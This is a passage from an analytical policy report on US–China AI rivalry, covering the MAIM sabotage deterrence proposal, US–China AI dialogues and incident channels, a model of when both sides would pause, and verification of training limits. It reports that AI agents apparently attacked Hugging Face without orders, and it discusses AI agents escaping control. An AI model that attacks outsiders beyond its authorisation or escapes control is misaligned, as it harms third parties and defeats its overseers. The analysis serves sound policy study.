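Leaders might also act on a mistaken belief about AI. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. Fearon doubts that a government would plan a nuclear first strike because AI had improved its chances of success. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

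### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon.

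Under MAIM, each government watches the other's AI projects. If one of them seems likely to give its owner dominance, the rival disrupts it, first through covert sabotage and then, if necessary, through open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Each side expects this, so neither attempts to build superintelligence alone. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

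In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds. The threat could therefore work even if the victim never learned who had sabotaged its project. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds, so it is an advocate's account of the debate.

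The plan works only if each government can see the other's AI projects, can damage them, and can convince the other that it would. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments can already do the damage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies also have lax security and fragile supply chains. To keep the threat credible, under the proposal governments would avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. They would also discuss which actions would provoke sabotage and eventually let each other inspect data centres.

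### Would the threat of sabotage work?

The most detailed criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. He thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is that governments could not tell when a rival had reached the point that calls for action. AI already does some of the work of building AI, and its share is growing gradually, so there may be no clear moment when that happens. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy agency would know less.

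Abecassis also warns that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months or years. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because a company can automate its research in private, whereas everyone can see a blackout.

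Inspections would make projects easier to see, but MIRI finds the argument circular because governments are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start with espionage and rough warnings and agree on better monitoring later. The period before such an agreement would be the most dangerous, since a false alarm could lead to an attack.

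Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis joined, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept going at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is small.

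If sabotage causes only delay, a government that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance might continue its project anyway. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND point out that a country loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, and that this spending would reveal its intentions. But companies also protect their data centres for ordinary reasons, such as keeping out thieves, and a rival might mistake better security for preparation to seize power.

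*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is another critique. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage with a lead of only months. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI improves AI, could turn a short lead into an enormous one. This reply is the weakest point in the case for attacking early, because a government would have to risk war over a jump in capability that nobody has yet seen.

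*Against racing to AGI* says mutual deterrence is better than racing in one respect, because it slows down both countries. But the paper warns that better security and surveillance could eventually make covert sabotage impossible. Governments would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, and a small dispute could escalate very quickly. This conflicts with the case for better security at AI companies, since protection that keeps out thieves may also keep out saboteurs.

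Abecassis would prefer to draw the line at something governments could see more easily, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in huge data centres. Both countries would then have to give up some of AI's benefits, and the United States would have to limit data centres it is already building. Brundage accepts that countries might threaten force in extreme cases to enforce safety standards they had already agreed on. That would make an attack easier to predict than under MAIM, but the countries would first have to reach the agreement that MAIM is meant to bring about.

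### Cyberattacks that nobody ordered

A crisis could also begin with an accident. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents were probably behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and the victim was an American company in peacetime. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company while the US and Chinese navies were on alert near Taiwan, Beijing might not have waited for an explanation or believed one.

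Governments have misread intrusions before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers got into Pentagon computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Officials had time to investigate, and nothing the hackers did looked like the start of an invasion.

There is evidence that AI agents can attack outsiders without orders and that governments can blame the wrong country, but the step from such a mistake to a war is conjecture. Fearon sees a possible benefit, because armies unsure whether hackers have got into their systems may be less confident about starting complex operations. Rendall and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a country enters a confrontation without knowing that its systems are compromised, and both sides expect to win.

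### Less time for decisions

Military AI can detect targets and recommend responses faster than people can. If one army uses it, its opponents may feel they have to do the same. Brundage calls the worst result a "flash war", in which each side's systems would react to the other's before any leader understood what was happening. The name comes from the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sharp fall in American share prices, which recovered within about half an hour. Prices began to recover after a futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, but no outside authority could impose such a pause on two armies.

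The comparison shows that automated systems can amplify one another's mistakes, but traders had already let computers buy and sell on their own. Armies can keep people in charge of the most important decisions, as Biden and Xi agreed to do for nuclear weapons in 2024. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and he thinks AI systems are unlikely to start one on their own in the near term. His evidence comes from wars in which people gave the orders, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen if people no longer gave them.

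Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might automate even nuclear decisions if it fears it is losing. A precedent is the Soviet "dead hand", which was built to make retaliation possible after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues also warn that leaders may trust AI advice too much in a crisis, when an enemy could be feeding the system false information. Leaders who stay formally in charge may have little real control if they have three minutes to decide and only a machine's summary to go on.

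### Is a fast race safer than a slow one?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage give opposite answers in the Perry World House collection. Kreps wants to shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She bases her argument on the security dilemma, in which a country arms to protect itself and frightens its rival into arming too. The dilemma is worse when neither country can tell what the other has or intends, and she cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as examples of what such uncertainty can do. Once AGI arrived, she argues, it could help governments predict how their rivals would react to a blockade or sanctions.

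Her proposal depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of compute developers use. She concedes that a country revealing its progress may fall behind one that hides it. Her Cold War example supports openness better than speed, since several of its crises came after both sides had nuclear weapons. Satellite photographs later reduced American fears of a missile gap without anyone building missiles faster.

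Brundage thinks the speed of AI development is itself a danger. The nuclear powers took years to develop the ideas and diplomatic habits that made deterrence fairly stable, but the balance in AI can change within weeks or months. A government that sees its rival pulling ahead may think it has almost no time left to act.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about dates. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, while he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so shortening it would gain little. If she is right, two decades of uncertainty could be dangerous, but governments would also have that time to improve monitoring. In either case, her argument is a better reason to make AI development more visible than to make it faster.

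### What would a war over Taiwan do to AI?

TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The company has begun production in Arizona, but most of its capacity is still on the island. A blockade could stop the factories without a strike on them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and chipmaking depends on foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals.

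Chips already in data centres would keep working, so American developers would keep their existing compute. But they could not add much more until factories elsewhere expanded, which would take years. Mueller notes that in such a war either country might also attack the other's AI sector, to weaken its armed forces or force it to negotiate. AI companies could become targets even if AI had not helped cause the war.

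Both countries depend on TSMC, but China depends on it less because its developers also use Huawei's chips, which are increasingly made in mainland China. Export controls therefore reduce what Chinese AI companies would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped. If fear of losing chips helps deter Beijing from attacking Taiwan, tighter controls may weaken that deterrent. If the Chinese government believed American AI was about to become unbeatable, it might even see stopping the factories as a benefit.

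The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan is well documented, but its influence on Beijing's decisions is conjecture. The damage a war would do to China's trade and the risk of defeat by American forces may matter far more to its leaders than chips, and China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry. Rendall and colleagues argue more cautiously that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

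AI could also affect China's chances of success in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in the attack. But he guesses that AI would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to move into the open, where sensors can find them.

### How other conflicts affect AI development

International tension can change AI development even without a war over AI, and the best evidence for this concerns military demand. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia, and recent wars prompted the Pentagon's large request for drones. It is less clear that spending on drones speeds up frontier AI, because drones need small models that can recognise a target without a radio link, not frontier models that need a data centre. Armies that want AI to plan operations or find software flaws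 would add more directly to demand for frontier models.

Trade disputes affect AI hardware. In October 2025, China announced that exporters would need case-by-case approval to sell rare earths for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. The following month, after Xi met Trump, it suspended the rules for a year. A long cut-off could delay new chips and data centres, which might give safety researchers more time. It would also encourage each country to build a supply chain the other could not interrupt, and each would then have less to lose from a complete break.

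Tension has also reduced official scientific contact. The two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024 but limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI. Personal ties have lasted better, since most Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions have stayed. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make joint safety research harder and companies more secretive. Both effects are plausible, but nobody appears to have measured how much safety research the two countries have lost.

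In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet Biden and Xi made their agreement on nuclear decisions only four months later. The Cuban missile crisis also led Washington and Moscow to set up their first hotline. Tension can therefore prevent an agreement or frighten governments into one. A serious AI accident during a war might have either effect, depending on whether leaders saw it as a shared danger or as an enemy attack.

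## Can the two countries agree on limits while they compete?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit the AI that either country develops. The most specific promise both governments have published, from November 2024, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government frightened enough of losing control of AI would gain from a mutual pause, but it would need a way to check that its rival had stopped too.

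### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese dismissed American concern about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

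American officials disagree about whether China's lack of interest was genuine. Sullivan thinks loss of control seemed abstract to a government that cared mostly about putting AI to use. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this because Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. Both accounts are American, and a Chinese participant could point out that Washington had spent the previous 19 months tightening its chip controls.

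That November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than the published wording. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. The promise has no legal force and no means of verifying compliance, and both countries probably gave up little by making it. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that they could agree on anything about AI.

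### New talks after Mythos

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they showed little interest until Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over the model led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Days before that summit, an American official said nobody had yet decided how formal the channel would be. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit led to a Board of Trade. But the two governments announced the AI channel only after their leaders met again in September.

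Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue on the weekend before the September summit. It was part of their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent said the two sides wanted a common view of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control, as Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports. Chinese officials had dismissed much the same worry in Geneva. Using trade negotiators gives the dialogue direct access to both leaders, but it also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as chip controls, which derailed the Geneva talks.

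After the summit, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds little difference between the two statements except in vocabulary. The White House wrote "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use the term, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". Both statements leave out more important details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

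The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) said in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that Chinese negotiators had left those details for November because time was short. It proposed that the two sides use the next round to define a "major risk", set deadlines for reporting and decide what happens to a side that fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a say.

Bessent described the American aims at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner on 10 November. He wanted the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, but warned against "any illusions" about their differences. Reports of the speech differ on whether the incident channel already existed. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026) says the two sides had already set it up, while Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists it among the aims of the talks.

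### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" in which AI plays a part, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called this one of the trip's major achievements. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times, relaying the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said AI must stay under human control but mentions no military promise.

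The evidence for this understanding is therefore weaker than for the one in Lima, which both governments published. Bessent also described it in two ways, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

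Trump went further than Bessent. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when they would be created, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. Yet at the Shenzhen summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may mean that he would accept a deal with Xi but not an international regulator.

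The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the only report to give that date. It describes preparations and doesn't show that the meeting took place. Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Talks there will have to divide their time between AI and tariffs, because the US–China trade truce expires on 10 January.

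### What would an incident channel need?

A government can't warn its rival about an accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its big AI companies report serious incidents at home. China requires this for serious cybersecurity incidents, while in the United States only California so far requires it for AI. Even a strict deadline starts only when the company notices the incident, and OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

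In 1971, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk starting a war. That was easier than a similar promise about AI would be, because each government owned all of its country's nuclear weapons, whereas private companies run almost all the AI agents that might cause an incident.

The two countries also have to agree on what is serious enough to report. Triolo suggests giving notice when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test if the victim had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm the staff with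 minor reports. A high one might delay a warning until the other country had already found the intrusion, and the warning would then sound like an excuse.

Sorting incidents by severity could reduce this problem. Technical staff could deal with small intrusions, and Triolo would place them in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems. Communication also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

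Secrecy is harder to deal with. A useful warning would include which computers an agent was using and which software flaws it had exploited. But the government that received the warning could use a flaw that others hadn't discovered to attack them. The sender would also reveal how capable its AI was. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives periods of tension depends on how it protects such information. It might help to send a short first notice with only what the other side needs to block the agent, then a fuller account after both countries have repaired the flaw.

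A message also doesn't prove that an attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Shutting the agents down at once and handing over some of their logs would be more convincing, but would also reveal more.

### When would both countries choose to pause?

An incident channel would not slow AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would choose, out of self-interest, to stop racing towards superintelligence. Critics used this model against Amodei's plan. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the pro-pause Future of Life Institute, and it has not been peer reviewed.

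In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and still wins does so safely. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Loss of control is worth −C to both. If W is 1, defeat is worth 0, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. The model allows a disaster to be much worse than the most feared defeat, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat it as no worse.

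Let p be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. It depends on the gap in capability and on σ, which sets how much chance affects the result. With σ at 0.1, a state whose rival pauses should pause too if

C > 5.2 × W × (1 − p) − 1.

If the rival races, the state should pause only if

C > 19.7 × W × (1 − p) − 1.

The multiplier 5.2 comes from (1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15, and 19.7 comes from 0.85 × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/0.15. The second condition is much harder to meet because a state that pauses alone gives its rival a speed advantage. In both cases, a state that expects to lose a fair contest has more reason to race.

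The table applies these formulas when the winner takes everything (W = 1). Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, so a state that is 0.2 behind cannot quite catch up by racing.

| Lead | Leader's p | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
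| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

When the two states are level, a fairly modest fear of catastrophe makes a mutual pause possible, but a race also remains stable unless that fear is very great. Each will stop only if it trusts the other to stop. A longer lead makes the leader willing to pause alone but the laggard harder to persuade. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard joins a pause only if C is above 3.6, compared with 1.6 at parity, because it would probably come second in a careful race. By this reasoning, a longer American lead might make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing.

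The leader could change that by making defeat less harmful to the laggard. If the laggard believed a promise to share some of the benefits, and W fell from 1 to 0.7 as a result, its threshold at a lead of 0.2 would fall from 3.6 to 2.2. Restraint is also easier when the winner is harder to predict. At parity, doubling σ lowers the threshold for joining a pause from 1.6 to 0.8, and the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how unpredictable the winner is.

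In the model, a mutual pause depends on both governments believing that racing is dangerous. If they put the risk at 5% instead of 15%, the threshold for a mutual pause at parity rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which researchers gave widely different answers. The model also favours a moratorium by assuming that a paused state runs no risk. And because somebody still wins when both pause, its "moratorium" is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban.

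Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, new AI safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence before it was shown to be safe. Most of this evidence is Western. If China is behind, the model depends most on what Beijing believes, and the evidence from China is mixed. Xi and his security minister have warned about AI, but in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

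### How could inspectors check a limit on training?

Roussel and colleagues mention the lack of verification as a practical obstacle but leave it out of their model. Calls to slow down, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, face the same obstacle once they cover both countries.

Computation used for training is the most practical thing to limit, because it needs equipment that inspectors can count. A few factories make almost all advanced chips, so an agreement could require the factories to register each chip and its owner to report where it went. Satellites can find large data centres from their buildings, cooling systems and power lines. Inspectors could then visit, compare the chips with the register and install seals or cameras.

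Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been doing. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of its model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a short stretch at random, rerun it from the developer's data and see whether the result matched the next fingerprint. If they did this on a sealed computer that both countries trusted, they could check the developer's account without taking away the model.

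A limit on the computation used to train a model would be easier to verify if the countries set it high. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. With cooling, they would use roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computation Kimi K2 Thinking needed, about 1,350 of the same chips could have trained it in 90 days on 2 megawatts, and they would fit in an ordinary commercial building. A limit low enough to cover such a model would require inspections at a very large number of sites.

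Some of the remaining problems involve hardware. Nobody has a reliable list of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and foreign monitors have no access to the factories that make Huawei's. A developer could also split training among several small data centres, though that would slow the training down. Monitoring devices would arouse suspicion. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians had proposed adding location tracking to exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

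Even if inspectors could find every chip, they might struggle to tell whether it was being used for training. In much of modern training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, which looks a lot like serving customers. Better methods also let developers do more with the same computation, so any limit on it would have to fall over time. The two countries would also have to decide how to respond to violations. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the threat to resume racing sustains an agreement only if each side would discover the other's cheating soon enough.

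### The sceptics' case

American officials suspect a trap too. The Los Angeles Times describes a fear in Washington that China will plead weakness and demand concessions. American officials now think they were wrong to give in to such demands when China joined the World Trade Organization and when the Obama administration negotiated with Beijing over hacking. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

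Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. According to VOA, he said China was close enough to believe it could catch up. The moratorium model partly supports his view. Near parity, each side has the most reason to race if it expects the other to, but a close laggard also stands to gain more from a mutual pause than a distant one does.

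Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He adds that Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. Bessent still says the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American developers to stay ahead, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. If American negotiators present a limit as a way to preserve the lead, Beijing will have good reason to suspect a trap.

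### Arms control between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons during the Cold War even though they distrusted each other. In May 1972, President Nixon went to Moscow and signed limits on missiles, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Each side could use satellites to count the other's launchers. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries inspected each other's missile sites and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

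The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union also signed in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme afterwards. Enemies can therefore keep an agreement that serves them both if each can see what the other is doing, but an agreement neither can check offers little protection. A training limit signed today would be more like the biological treaty than the missile treaties, because nobody has built a system for checking compliance.

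The Soviet Union was also roughly level with the United States in nuclear weapons when the main limits began. In 2020, China refused to join American and Russian talks because its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. When Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ. China might similarly refuse to freeze AI development while it is behind, unless the limit left it room to catch up or gave it something else it valued.

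Rules on testing before release would require less of both countries. Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue next consider what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to Bessent's wish to exchange testing practices. Each government could enforce such rules on its own companies without letting in foreign inspectors. California might also try some arrangements before Washington does, as state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to 玉渊谭天.

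Each country could partly check the other's results by testing released models. American testers can already download many Chinese models, but Chinese testers cannot download the best American ones. An agreement on testing might therefore need American developers to open their models to evaluators Beijing trusts, which they would probably resist for fear of distillation.
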